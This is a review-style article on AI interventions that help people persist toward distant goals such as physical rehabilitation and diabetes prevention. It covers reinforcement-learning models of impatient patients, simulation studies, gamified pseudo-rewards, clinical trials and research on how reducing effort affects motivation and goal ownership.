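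Few systems choose between kinds of help in this way. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of systems that adapt to their users, concludes that researchers have made more progress on deciding whether a system should act than on deciding how, and that they mostly study one kind of intervention at a time.

In the framework, an intervention lasts for one step, after which the burden or discount factor returns to its old value. But the modelled patient plans as if the change were permanent. In the simplified chain from before, each session has a burden of 1, quitting is worth 1, recovery is worth 10 and the discount factor is 0.8. A patient five steps from recovery quits without help. If the app halves the burden of tonight's session, the patient plans as if the burden of every later session will be halved too. Carrying on then seems worth 1.60, more than quitting, so the patient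 exercises. But tomorrow's burden will be 1 again, so carrying on is really worth only 0.42, and a patient who understood this would quit.

The patient's forecast would be accurate if the help lasted. But the patient exercises without help from four steps away, so an AI that is penalized for each intervention stops helping at that point. The approach therefore depends on people not noticing that the help always ends. Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that their modelled person does not learn. They also leave out habituation, the well-documented tendency for interventions to lose their effect when repeated.

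### Three windows

In the same example, halving the effort cost or raising the discount factor to 0.9 changes the patient's choice only at five steps from recovery. Nofshin and colleagues prove that in every chainworld, the AI's best policy limits any interventions to a single range of distances from the goal. The AI does nothing farther away, where intervening wouldn't change the patient's choice, or closer in, where the patient needs no help.

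The proof compares three thresholds for the patient, each the highest level at which the patient still skips: $t_0$ without help, $t_b$ with a reduced burden and $t_\gamma$ with a raised discount factor. The AI has its own threshold, $t_{AI}$, below which it would lose more by intervening than it would gain from getting the patient to recovery.

| Patient's level | Best choice for the AI | Reason |
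|---|---|---|
| At or below $t_0$, $t_b$ and $t_\gamma$ | Nothing | No single intervention changes the choice |
| Within reach of help, but at or below $t_{AI}$ | Nothing | Help would work but costs too much |
| Above $t_{AI}$ and above $t_b$ or $t_\gamma$, up to $t_0$ | The intervention that works, or the cheaper one if both do | Help changes the choice |
| Above $t_0$ | Nothing | The patient exercises anyway |

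The designer's choice of rewards therefore determines who gets help. Suppose that half of all sessions add strength and the patient needs help over three levels, which takes six interventions on average. If the AI loses 2 points per intervention and gains 10 for recovery, helping leaves it 2 points down on average, so it will help only if the penalty for letting the patient quit is more than 2 points. (This ignores the AI's own discounting.) Nofshin and colleagues say that an AI that loses many points per intervention waits until the person is closer to the goal. In the chain itself, though, waiting amounts to letting the patient quit, because a patient who needs help and doesn't get it skips every evening, and skipping never adds strength.

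Two equally impatient people can need different help. Nofshin and colleagues compare two patients who both have a discount factor of only 0.1, on a chain with five levels below recovery. One patient has a burden of 2 points per session, and the AI can do nothing until the last level, where it raises the discount factor. When the burden is only 0.3, as it is for the other patient, the AI reduces it at the two lowest levels, uses either intervention at the next two, and does not intervene at the last.

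The theorem also has a converse. If the best way to help someone has the three-window shape, then some chainworld leads the AI to the same interventions, even if it describes the person badly in other respects. Nofshin and colleagues call two models of a person "AI equivalent" when they lead to the same best policy for the AI. A chainworld can therefore stand in for people whose risk of dropping out falls as they near the goal, people whose progress has several dimensions that reduce to one distance, and people who could quit at any point because of a sudden event such as a new injury. It also covers people for whom interventions backfire, because the AI should treat them like those for whom interventions have no effect.

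Some present-biased people fall outside this class. Suppose a patient counts everything after the present step at half its value, recovery is worth 7, and three steps take 1.5, 0.5 and 4 points of effort. At the start, the effort looks like $1.5+\tfrac12(0.5+4)=3.75$, more than the 3.5 that recovery seems worth, so the patient needs help. At the second step, the effort looks like only 2.5, and the patient continues alone. At the third, it is 4, and the patient needs help again. An AI with the three-window policy can intervene during only one stretch, so it will either waste help on the second step or fail to help on the first or third.

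### Tests on simulated patients

Nofshin and colleagues tested the approach in 200 trials of 15 episodes each. Each trial used a new simulated patient with randomly drawn parameters, and each episode was one run through the programme. They reported results only for patients who could reach the goal with the best possible help, which an "oracle" policy provided. The method competed against five alternatives:

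- reducing the burden every time
- raising the discount factor every time
- choosing at random
- learning the value of each intervention directly from experience, without a model of the patient ("model-free" learning)
- estimating how each state leads to the next, then planning from those estimates ("model-based" learning)

When the simulated patients really were chainworlds, the chain-based method matched the oracle after the fewest episodes. Model-free learning needed hundreds of episodes to do better than chance. Model-based learning did worse as the patient's world grew, and on large two-dimensional grids it was no better than random choice even after 15 episodes. This was because it had to estimate more quantities for every added state, while the chain-based method still had only eleven to estimate.

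In the harder tests, some of the method's assumptions were wrong. For example, one of the patient's parameters varied from step to step, or the patient sometimes chose badly. Nofshin and colleagues report that their method was best in 9 of 12 tests when the assumptions were mildly wrong, although by their published averages it was ahead in 10. When the assumptions were severely wrong, it was ahead in seven by the same measure. It did clearly worse than the best alternative when it misjudged how far the patient was from recovery. Misjudging how close the patient was to quitting did less harm, so an app of this kind can work without a full account of why people drop out if it measures progress toward the goal well.

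Every method, including the oracle, performed poorly when the burden changed unpredictably. When the burden varied by up to half a point, the AI's average score in the sixth episode was −14.5, compared with −5.5 when the value of recovery varied by the same amount. One possible reason is that the burden has a larger effect on when people quit. In the simplified chain, subtracting half a point from the value of recovery moves the quitting point only from 4.11 to 3.95 steps, while adding half a point to the burden of every session moves it to 3.24. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that apps should track things that predict burden, such as mood.

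No human took part in these tests. Scores from a sixth episode also assume that a person comes back for six runs, but someone who has given up on physical therapy may not come back at all. Nofshin described a study with real language learners, meant to test whether the framework improves what people do, as ongoing in 2025 with no results yet. Like rehabilitation, language learning is hard at first and its benefits come late, but participants are easier to recruit.

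Some evidence from a related problem suggests that a policy trained on simulated people can work on real ones. *Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) trained a system to decide when students should get access to generative AI. Its simulated students were based on data from only nine people, and some of their parameters later proved moderately wrong. The policy still produced significant differences between groups of real participants. The study attributes this largely to rewards that encoded teaching principles, so the rewards may have compensated for a weak model of the learner. The study covered one type of short session on one topic and did not follow participants over time.

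### Modelling hyperbolic people as exponential

The chainworld's exponential discounting is less realistic than hyperbolic discounting but much easier to plan with. Standard methods calculate the value of a state from that of the next, and this shortcut fails when the discount rate changes with delay. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) asked how much an AI loses by using the wrong discount curve.

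Their simulated person can reach a goal worth 1 or settle for a nearer "distractor" that is worth less, such as watching television instead of exercising. The AI can make the person less impatient or do nothing. The two possible errors are defined by comparison with an AI that plans with the correct hyperbolic model:

- A missed intervention is one that the correct model calls for and the exponential model does not.
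- An unnecessary intervention is one that the exponential model calls for and the correct model does not.

Moore and colleagues treat missed interventions as worse, because the person then fails to reach the goal, whereas unnecessary ones are only annoying.

Economists already had a way to turn a hyperbolic discounter into an exponential one, by treating discounting as the risk that a reward disappears before it arrives. If the risk per step is a constant $\lambda$, the chance that the reward survives $t$ steps is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which is exponential discounting. If the person is unsure of the risk, and it follows an exponential distribution with mean $k$, the average chance of survival is $1/(1+kt)$, which is hyperbolic discounting. Replacing the uncertain risk with its mean gives an exponential discounter with a discount factor of $e^{-k}$.

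Moore and colleagues derive a different one. Suppose that the distractor is worth $r$ and arrives after $m$ steps, and the goal arrives $\Delta$ steps later. The hyperbolic person takes the distractor if

$$r\ge\frac{1+km}{1+k(m+\Delta)}.$$

An exponential discounter with factor $\gamma$ takes it if $r\ge\gamma^\Delta$. To avoid missing anyone who will take the distractor, the AI needs $\gamma^\Delta$ to be no larger than the fraction above. This is hardest to satisfy when the distractor is immediate and the goal is one step behind it, and solving for $\gamma$ in that case gives the "safe" factor

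$$\gamma_{\text{safe}}=\frac{1}{1+k}.$$

A discount factor smaller than $1/(1+k)$ is also safe, but it makes the AI overestimate the person's impatience and so make more unnecessary interventions. This applies to $e^{-k}$, which is smaller than $1/(1+k)$ for anyone who discounts at all. The table shows the smallest immediate distractor that would tempt a person with $k=1$ away from a goal worth 1, and the AI's prediction of this value with three discount factors.

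| Delay of the goal | Actual person | AI with $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=0.50$ | AI with $e^{-k}=0.37$ | AI with 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 2 steps | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| 3 steps | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

When the goal is three steps away, a distractor worth 0.30 tempts the person, but an AI that uses 0.70 predicts that the person will hold out and fails to intervene. A distractor worth 0.10 does not tempt the person, but an AI that uses $e^{-k}$ intervenes anyway, while one that uses the safe factor does not.

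The proof that the AI never misses a necessary intervention assumes that actions always have their intended result, that there is no burden along the way, and that the person never chooses at random. The AI also needs the value of $k$, which Moore and colleagues propose to estimate with existing questionnaires about money. Finally, it must assume that its help removes all impatience. This eliminates the far window of the chainworld policy, in which the AI stays idle because no intervention would work.

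Moore and colleagues then dropped the first three conditions in simulations of 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states. The AI had to learn how each environment worked as it went. The exponential models with the safe factor and with $e^{-k}$ both led to more reward than the hyperbolic model, even though every simulated person was hyperbolic.

The hyperbolic model predicted people's valuations more accurately, and when the AI knew the environment in advance, it did as well as the oracle. It did worse when the AI also had to learn the environment. Hyperbolic planning requires averaging over many exponential models, in this case 500 samples, and errors in what the AI had learned about the environment distorted the result. The model then sometimes predicted that people would head for the goal when they would not. The AI gained 1 point if the person reached the goal and lost 1 if the person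 took the distractor, but lost only 0.1 for each intervention, so one missed intervention could reduce its score as much as twenty unnecessary ones. An AI with the safe factor also misjudged people, but mostly by helping too much.

Helping every time was not a good policy either, because 80 percent of its decisions were unnecessary interventions and their drawbacks added up. The simulations may still overstate the advantage of a cautious model, because every run began in a state where the best policy was to intervene, which favours an AI that intervenes readily. The advantage of a fixed safe factor over one that the AI learned from behaviour was also largest when the goal was close. It shrank as the goal moved farther away, so Moore and colleagues suggest starting with the safe factor and adjusting it as data come in.

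Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also found that when inferring an expert's goals from a few examples of their choices, it often helped to assume that the expert looks less far ahead than they really do. Assuming a longer horizon allows more patterns of behaviour to count as sensible, which makes it easy to settle on the wrong one when there is little data. An app with only a few weeks of sessions has the same reason to prefer a simple model.

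Neither result shows that exponential models are good enough for people who break their own plans. In Moore and colleagues' simulations, the person who discounts hyperbolically does not reconsider as time passes, so the simulations never include a patient who plans on Sunday to exercise on Thursday and then doesn't.

### Finding out why someone quits

Even with a perfect record of someone's behaviour, it may not be possible to tell why they give up. The three patients below have the starting values of the simplified chain, except where the table gives different ones.

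| Patient | Difference | Quitting point unaided | With half the effort cost | With the discount factor raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | $g=0.7$ | 3.15 | 4.14 | 4.11 |
| Cares less about recovery | $G=7$ | 3.11 | 4.47 | 4.13 |
| Finds exercise harder | $c=1.5$ | 3.24 | 4.76 | 4.24 |

All three work when they are three steps from the goal and quit when they are four steps away. Either intervention gets all three to work from four steps away, but they still quit at five. An app could observe them at every distance, try both interventions, and still be unable to tell them apart.

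If the app is only meant to get tonight's session done, this hardly matters, because the same help works for everyone. But the patient who values recovery at 7 may have other priorities, which affects whether the app should push them at all.

*Discovering User Types* (Ankile, Ham and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to work out in advance which traits an observer can infer from behaviour. It gives a simulated person a discount factor and a level of confidence, which is how likely the person thinks an action is to have its intended result. It then maps what the person would do for every combination of the two. Where behaviour changes along one axis of the map, observing it reveals something about that trait. In worlds like the chain, where people choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away, behaviour changes as the discount factor rises but generally not as confidence does.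 An observer can therefore distinguish patient people from impatient ones but learns little about their confidence.

The same maps can help an AI choose which intervention to try on a new patient. In a chain-like world, raising the discount factor is more likely to change behaviour than building confidence. Confidence matters more when a shortcut carries a risk, as when an intense exercise programme could speed up recovery or cause another injury. Ankile and colleagues found that several standard test environments gave maps of the same basic shape, so a lesson from one may carry over to another. Their maps do not vary how much the person values the goal, and Nofshin notes that placing a low value on the goal is easily confused with impatience.

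Observing the same person in a different situation can help. Suppose the three patients can have 7.5 points now or 10 points one step later. The impatient one takes the 7.5, because 10 points one step later are worth only 7 to them now, while the other two wait. To tell those two apart, the AI can offer 1.2 points, paid at once, for an equally tiring task. Only the one who finds exercise harder refuses. This works only if people discount such payments the same way they discount recovery.

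*AMBER*, by Nitschke, Ankile and colleagues, automates the choice of such tests. Its algorithm looks for the environments in which a person's choices would reveal the most about what that person values. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that chooses each new environment based on what it has already learned. The paper also warns that conclusions from a single environment, however much data supports them, can fail if the way that environment works changes even slightly. A rehabilitation app has less freedom to change the environment than these algorithms assume, because a patient has one injury and one programme. It would probably have to ask questions or vary small parts of the programme.

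### Matching the help to the obstacle

If the app did know what was holding a patient back, it would still have to choose the right help. Shin, Swaroop and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this question in an earlier version of the chain, with four kinds of intervention:

- reducing the burden, for example by having patients plan exactly when and where they will exercise
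- making quitting less attractive, for example with a streak that the patient would lose
- raising the discount factor, by wording the choice so that the future consequence of skipping is explicit
- raising confidence that exercise works, for example with graphs of progress

They then calculated the AI's best policy for four kinds of simulated patient. When patients were far from the goal, the best policy for all four kinds was to reduce the burden or make quitting less attractive. Closer to the goal, the AI raised the discount factor of impatient and overconfident patients and the confidence of farsighted and underconfident ones.

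Farsighted patients need more confidence because their patience is already near its limit. In Shin and colleagues' model, the discount factor and the perceived chance of success cannot exceed 1, so raising them has a limited effect. Burden has no such limit, because an intervention can turn it into enjoyment, and someone who enjoys the exercises will do them however far off recovery is. Removing the burden without making the exercises enjoyable is not enough, because a distant recovery still loses too much value to delay. The advice to start with burden therefore depends on whether an app can make exercise enjoyable.

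The policies also relied on the assumption that every intervention has its maximum effect. For one underconfident patient near the goal, raising confidence had to achieve at least 75 percent of its maximum effect to change the choice, while reducing the burden needed nearly 100 percent. An app would need information about both the patient's problem and how strongly each intervention affects that patient.

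### Planning around later lapses

An AI can plan around what people are likely to do instead of changing how they weigh the future. In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) simulated someone who wants to eat at a vegan restaurant and has an AI drive them there. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The person discounts hyperbolically, so when they get close to the shop, they take over the car and stop for a doughnut, which they later regret. A detour would avoid the shop but take two extra steps.

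The AI can only propose each move, and the person can always override it with a little effort. The AI doesn't know how much effort an override takes or how steeply the person discounts future rewards. In the simulations, it first proposed the shortest route, and the person overrode it. The AI inferred enough from this to propose a detour in later runs, which the person allowed.

Whether the AI could help the person avoid the doughnuts depended on how much effort it took to override it. When overriding took very little effort, the person took control whenever they disagreed, and the AI could not help. When it took moderate effort, they accepted the detour. When it took a lot, the AI could drive straight past the doughnuts whatever the person wanted at that moment. The detour changes only which temptations the person comes near, not their burden or discounting, so it suits the broken plans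 that exponential models cannot represent. But an AI that relies on people not bothering to object can also lead them somewhere they don't want to go. In a separate simulation where the person was right and the AI was wrong, the AI learned a better policy from being overridden, which could not happen if overriding took too much effort.

In chess, the best move for a computer may be a bad move for a beginner, who won't find the precise follow-up that makes it work. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. They trained a model of human play on 256 million positions from online games to predict which moves players of a given strength will make and how their games will end. Their method recommends the move with the best expected result if the player carries on as usual, mistakes included. In simulations where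 players received a single piece of advice, the method's advice led to better results than advice from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, at every level of skill. The advantage in win rate was more than two percentage points for weak players and about 0.3 for very strong ones.

In one study, 20 club players played 600 chess games, each starting just after a move chosen by a typical human, by the chess engine Stockfish, or by a method that allows for the player's mistakes. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the third kind of move. The weakest group's win rate was more than 35 percentage points higher than after Stockfish's moves. Players rated above 2000 did equally well after Stockfish's moves and the method's.

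These effects are large, but Narayanan and colleagues chose positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points, because a fair sample of positions would have required tens of thousands of games. The players also could not reject the advice. A physiotherapist might apply the same idea by prescribing a modest routine that a patient will keep up instead of a better one that the patient will do badly or drop. But chess players and patients make mistakes for different reasons, so the study supports the principle but is weak evidence of how much it would help in rehabilitation.

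Frequent help changes which advice is best. The method assumes that the player will get no more help after each recommendation, whereas the patient in the chainworld assumes that help will continue. When the AI intervened often enough in the simulated games, Stockfish's moves became the better choice because the AI could play the difficult follow-up. For the weakest players, the AI had to make more than about half of the moves before this happened, but for the strongest, about one move in twenty was enough.

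Choosing when to intervene is harder than choosing the move. If the AI can help only once, helping now means it can't help later, when the player may need it more, and it cannot know which positions will come up. For repeated help, Narayanan and colleagues have the AI intervene whenever the expected gain exceeds a fixed threshold. They leave the best timing as an open problem.

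## What lower effort does while the help lasts

In the chainworld models, a patient keeps working at a greater distance from the goal when sessions take less effort, because the modeller defined the patient that way. Only trials can establish whether AI support has the same effect on people, and trials rarely change effort alone. An app that makes exercise easier usually also sends reminders, awards badges and saves people a trip, and any of these could keep someone going.

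### An AI-led diabetes prevention programme

*An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 368 adults with overweight or obesity and prediabetes, which means blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes. Half were referred to remote group sessions with human coaches, held weekly for 16 weeks and then every two to four weeks. The other half were referred to an app called Sweetch and given a scale that sends its readings to the phone. Both programmes lasted a year. After the referral, the researchers did nothing to encourage participation, so people could stop taking part about as easily as ordinary patients can.

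The app had no human coaches, and Mathioudakis (2026) notes in *AI for Diabetes Prevention* that it had no large language model either. A reinforcement learning algorithm learned which messages got a response and when. To reach the trial's health target, people had to stay out of the diabetic range and either lose 5 percent of their weight, lose 4 percent while exercising for 150 minutes a week, or lower their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, by 0.2 percentage points. The completion counts below appear in the systematic review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*.

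| | AI-led (183 people) | Human-led (185 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 171 (93.4%) | 153 (82.7%) |
| Completed | 117 (63.9%) | 93 (50.3%) |
| Reached the health target | 58 (31.7%) | 59 (31.9%) |

The completion rate was 13.7 percentage points higher for the AI-led programme than for the human-led one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.6 to 23.7. About half of this gap arose because more people started the AI-led programme. Among those who started, 68 percent completed the AI-led programme and 61 percent the human-led one, a difference that chance alone could produce in groups of this size. The people who started are also no longer random samples. The app may have drawn in less determined people who would never have turned up to a first session with a coach, which would make it look worse at keeping people than it is.

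Although more of the AI group completed the programme, the two groups reached the health target equally often. The AI group exercised more (a median of 210 minutes a week against 174), but fewer of its members lost 5 percent of their weight (17 percent against 20). Staying with an app for a year may take less commitment than attending sessions for a year, in which case completion is weaker evidence of effort. The trial rules out only that the AI-led programme did worse by more than 8.2 points, so it may still have done modestly better or worse.

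The researchers attribute the higher participation to easier access, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025). Scheduling is a common reason people never begin such programmes, and an app has no schedule. But the trial compared whole programmes, so it can't isolate the effect of any one part. Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) came closest to separating the parts in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, which analysed 151 people from the AI group, 128 of whom rated the app's features after a year.

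| What the app did | What this changes | Share who agreed that it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Let people begin at any time | Effort of starting | Not in the survey |
| Recorded weight and activity, largely automatically | Effort of monitoring progress | 50% for the scale, 47% for weight tracking, 45% for activity tracking |
| Sent messages chosen by the algorithm | Reminders | 29% |
| Offered achievements, challenges, competitions and a leaderboard | Small rewards on the way | Most common answer for each was "neutral" |

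None of the features in the table makes a brisk walk less tiring. People most valued the features that took over a chore connected with the goal, and rated the messages, where the AI did most of its work, much lower. These ratings are weak evidence of effect, since a message can prompt someone to go for a walk and they may not credit it a year later. People who had given up early were also less likely to take the survey.

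Use of the app fell gradually over the year. The median participant opened it on 98 of about 330 days. The odds of reaching the health target were 2.6 times as high for the most active third of participants as for the least active third, but Lalani and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. Motivated people may be more likely both to open the app and to lose weight, and early weight loss may make the app more fun to open. People who used the app less over time had not necessarily given up on the goal, because some may have learned what they needed and carried on without the app.

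Mathioudakis reports that participants preferred human coaching to AI coaching, so liking the AI better doesn't explain why people stayed either. EMJ's *AI Unsatisfying for Diabetes Prevention Coaching*, a report on that comparison, suggests giving future systems more social accountability, the sense that someone will notice if you stop.

### Courses and coaching

In education, the evidence concerns motivation more than completion. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, cites a study in which Iranian students of English who had help from ChatGPT outperformed a control group in writing accuracy and motivation. It also cites programmes of 8 to 12 weeks with Duolingo and similar tools that increased motivation to learn a language. One of these programmes seems to have worked by making students feel more in control, less anxious and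 more confident. These changes reduce a student's doubt that trying harder will improve performance, which could keep the student going even if every exercise took as much effort as before.

Students who become more motivated can still drop out. The average motivation score on a course's final questionnaire could also rise simply because the least motivated students left before answering it. Trials that count everyone who enrolled, as the diabetes trial did, avoid this problem.

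Coaching raises a different question about whether the AI adds anything to the exercise it leads people through. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI coach helped people set career goals. After two weeks, the coached group had made more progress than people without support, but no more than people who had filled in a written questionnaire covering the same reflection. Comparing the AI only with no support would therefore have overstated its effect. The AI did differ from the questionnaire in that people felt accountable to it.

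### Habituation

Reminders are the easiest kind of help to automate, but they lose their effect as people get used to them. A suggestion to go for a walk may be welcome at first and hardly noticed by the end of the month.

Researchers can measure this with a micro-randomized trial, which randomizes occasions as well as people. Several times a day, the app randomly either sends a suggestion or does not, and a wristband counts the steps that follow. Each participant therefore has occasions with and without a suggestion. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) explains how to test for habituation. If people get used to the suggestions or find them burdensome, the difference in steps between the two kinds of occasion should shrink as the study goes on.

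The first trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, found such a decline. For six weeks, 44 adults could receive suggestions suited to their circumstances up to five times a day. At the start, a suggestion to walk added 271 steps to the next half hour, more than doubling the count. Over the whole trial, it added an average of 59 steps, or 24 percent. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that by day 29 the effect was no longer detectable. The app sent a suggestion on 60 percent of the possible occasions, so someone who was always available would have received about 84 by then. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no clear effect at any point.

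A later version used reinforcement learning to decide when a suggestion was worth sending. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) gives early figures for eight people, seven of whom walked more after the suggestions began than in a first week without any. The average gain was 125 steps per half hour. But there was no control group, and people who have just joined a walking study may walk more anyway.

Another difficulty with longer studies is that people who give up leave little data. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* uses data from ten people in a yearlong HeartSteps trial. It includes only people who were missing less than 40 percent of their key data and whose behaviour varied enough to model. That selection is reasonable for modelling how engagement and walking affect each other, but we can learn little from it about people who stopped wearing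 the tracker partway through.

Repetition can also make a behaviour easier. *HabitWalk* (Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues, 2024) followed 24 people for 105 days as they tried to make a habit of a 15-minute brisk walk tied to a daily cue. Each day, an app had a 50 percent chance of prompting them and, separately, a 50 percent chance of asking for a commitment. The growth of the habit differed greatly from person to person. Prompts would have less effect over time both on someone who now walks automatically and no longer needs them and on someone who has started ignoring them, but only the second case is a problem.

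The diabetes trial suggests that a learning algorithm does not prevent people from losing interest in an app, since use of Sweetch fell even though it adapted its messages to each person for a year. Lalani and colleagues list fading novelty as one possible reason, but they could not separate it from the others.

Habituation matters more the longer a person needs help. In the simplified chain, a patient five steps from recovery needs help only once, but one who needs it over three levels, with half the sessions failing, may need it six times or more. If an app has already intervened on evenings when the patient would have exercised anyway, its interventions will have less effect on evenings when the patient needs them. Penalizing the AI for each intervention, as Nofshin and colleagues do, therefore helps limit habituation as well as annoyance.

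### Points that bring the payoff forward

Rewards are easier than reminders to separate from effort, because an experimenter can leave the work unchanged and alter only the points attached to it. In 2019, a team of psychologists and computer scientists published a method for calculating those points, called optimal gamification. It adds a pseudo-reward to each action, on top of whatever the action really brings. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the pseudo-reward is

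$$f=\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s),$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state to someone who makes the best possible choices from there on. The points measure how much a move improves or worsens a person's prospects. If $r$ is the move's real immediate reward, the person now sees $r+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s)$. The last term is the same for every available move, and the first two add up to the move's long-run value. The move that looks best right now is therefore also the best in the long run, so even someone who never thinks past this evening will choose it.

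The patient is five steps from recovery. Each session has a burden of 1 point, recovery earns 10 points and quitting earns 1. If the designer calculates without discounting, being five steps away is worth 5 points and being four steps away is worth 6, so a session earns 1 pseudo-point. Quitting gives up prospects worth 5 points, so it earns −5 pseudo-points.

| Tonight's choice | Real reward tonight | Pseudo-reward | What the patient sees |
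|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Quit | 1 | −5 | −4 |

A theorem from machine learning guarantees that points of this form never change which course of action is best for a perfect planner with the same discount factor the designer used. Bonuses set by intuition have no such guarantee. The patient in this example has a discount factor of 0.8, but the designer used no discounting, so the guarantee does not apply and the points can change the patient's choice. At five steps, where the patient would otherwise quit, they make exercising the better option. If the designer had also used 0.8, the points would have left quitting as the best choice at five steps. The 2019 team interpreted the discount factor as the chance that the opportunity still exists at the next step, which makes it a fact about the world instead of a measure of impatience.

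In the first of four experiments, 186 people played a game routing an aircraft between cities, where the best route included a large loss on the way to a larger gain. The median player lost 18.75 points per round without help and gained 5 with the calculated pseudo-rewards. A hand-designed bonus for every flight that brought the aircraft closer to the most profitable city did not significantly improve performance, because it also rewarded a bad short cut. The second experiment, with 316 people, showed the pseudo-rewards as stars. These helped when the number of stars already included the real profit or loss, but not when players had to add the two themselves.

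The third experiment comes closest to a test of persistence. It gave 111 people a to-do list of the same five writing assignments, ten days to finish them, and a 20-dollar bonus only if they finished all five. Of those who saw calculated points or virtual dollars beside each task, 85 percent finished, compared with 56 percent of the rest. A list with equal points for every task did no better than a plain one, so points alone didn't help.

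Nearly all of this gain came from getting people started. The calculated points raised the share who completed the first assignment from 60 to 87 percent. Of those who completed it, 95 percent finished the list, with or without points. So the experiment gives good evidence that bringing a payoff forward can get people started, but hardly any evidence about people who falter in the middle.

In the fourth experiment, a second set of five assignments was worth only one dollar in total. About 11 percent of people with calculated points wasted time on it, compared with 33 percent of those without points and 42 percent of those whose points depended only on a task's length. The share who finished the valuable project rose only from 35 to 42 percent, which could be due to chance. People with calculated points did not feel less free or more manipulated. The participants were online workers doing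 short, well-defined tasks for money. Neither to-do list ran for more than ten days, and the HeartSteps suggestions took longer than that to lose their effect.

### Effort as part of what makes a goal valuable

Help of this kind rests on the assumption that a goal's worth is separate from the effort of reaching it, so an app can reduce the effort without changing the worth. *A computational account of why more valuable goals seem to require more* observes that most models of choice make the same assumption, although psychologists have reported for decades that effort inflates the value people see in its result. One explanation is effort justification, in which people come to value something more after working hard for it because the work would otherwise seem foolish.

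Inzlicht and colleagues argue that effort can add value before and during the work as well as after it. People choose mountain climbing and ultramarathons partly because they are hard. If patients anticipate that value, an app that makes their exercises easier could make recovery less attractive while they are still deciding whether to continue, as well as leaving them less proud once they recover.

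The value that effort adds seems to depend on who benefits. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* reports that effort raised the value of people's own rewards afterwards, whereas rewards for someone else lost value before, during and after the work. People do rehabilitation for themselves, so an app that reduces the effort might remove something they value.

In *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, participants strongly preferred the easier of two tasks. Some sometimes chose the harder one, especially for a larger reward, but they were mainly people whose performance suffered little from the difficulty, so some of what looks like a love of effort may just be skill.

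Chi and colleagues tested how commitment changes when an AI does some of the work of setting goals. All 470 participants reflected on the past year with the same guidance. One group then wrote three personal goals, while the other received goals that a language model had written from their reflections. The AI's goals scored much higher on a standard checklist, whose criteria include being specific, measurable and tied to a date. But the participants who received them felt less ownership of their goals, rated them as less important and were less committed to them. All three differences exceeded one standard deviation, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

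Two weeks later, 73 percent of those who had written their own goals had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47 percent of those whose goals an AI had written. Differences in how much people felt the goals were their own statistically explained all of the effect on motivation and part of the effect on action. This sense of ownership fell most among people with little confidence in their abilities, who are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

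This is the strongest evidence here that saving effort can weaken people's pursuit of a goal they still have. But the researchers controlled only who wrote the goals and measured how much people felt the goals were their own, so another effect of writing, such as remembering the goals better, could explain part of the result. The study also had no group without goals, so an AI-written goal might still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise never have set one.

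Research on writing has similar findings. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two kinds of AI writing help reduced people's sense of ownership, and personalization restored some of it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people can feel more ownership when the interface gets them to write longer prompts. In these cases, putting back some of the person's own work helps. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that leaving people passive in the early, creative part of a job can make them less satisfied and their work worse, even though it saves time. It also reports that stronger writers may suffer most.

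*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in four online experiments with more than 3,500 people. Those who worked with generative AI performed better on that task, but when they moved on to another task without it, they reported more boredom and less intrinsic motivation, or interest in the work itself. Because the loss appeared after the help ended, this is less direct evidence about persistence during the help than the study of AI-written goals.

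The kind of effort an AI removes probably matters more than the amount. The connected scale in the diabetes trial saved people from writing down a number, and they rated it above everything else in the app. The goal-writing model saved its users perhaps ten minutes of deciding what they wanted, and many then didn't act on the goals. An app for the patient with the injured shoulder could count repetitions and log sessions, but it should be slower to set the patient's goal for recovery.

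### When easier help makes people quit earlier

We can use the simplified chain to estimate the size of the risk. The table shows how many steps from recovery the patient quits when halving the burden also makes recovery worth less to them.

| Burden per session | Worth of recovery | Quitting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no help) | 10 | 4.11 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5.70 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4.92 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 4.11 |
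| 0.5 | 6 | 3.98 |

Recovery can lose more than a third of its worth before the help does harm. That margin is ample for an app that counts repetitions, but it may be too small for one that takes over the goal itself. The goal-writing experiment doesn't show whether it is, because standard deviations on a rating scale don't convert into points of worth.

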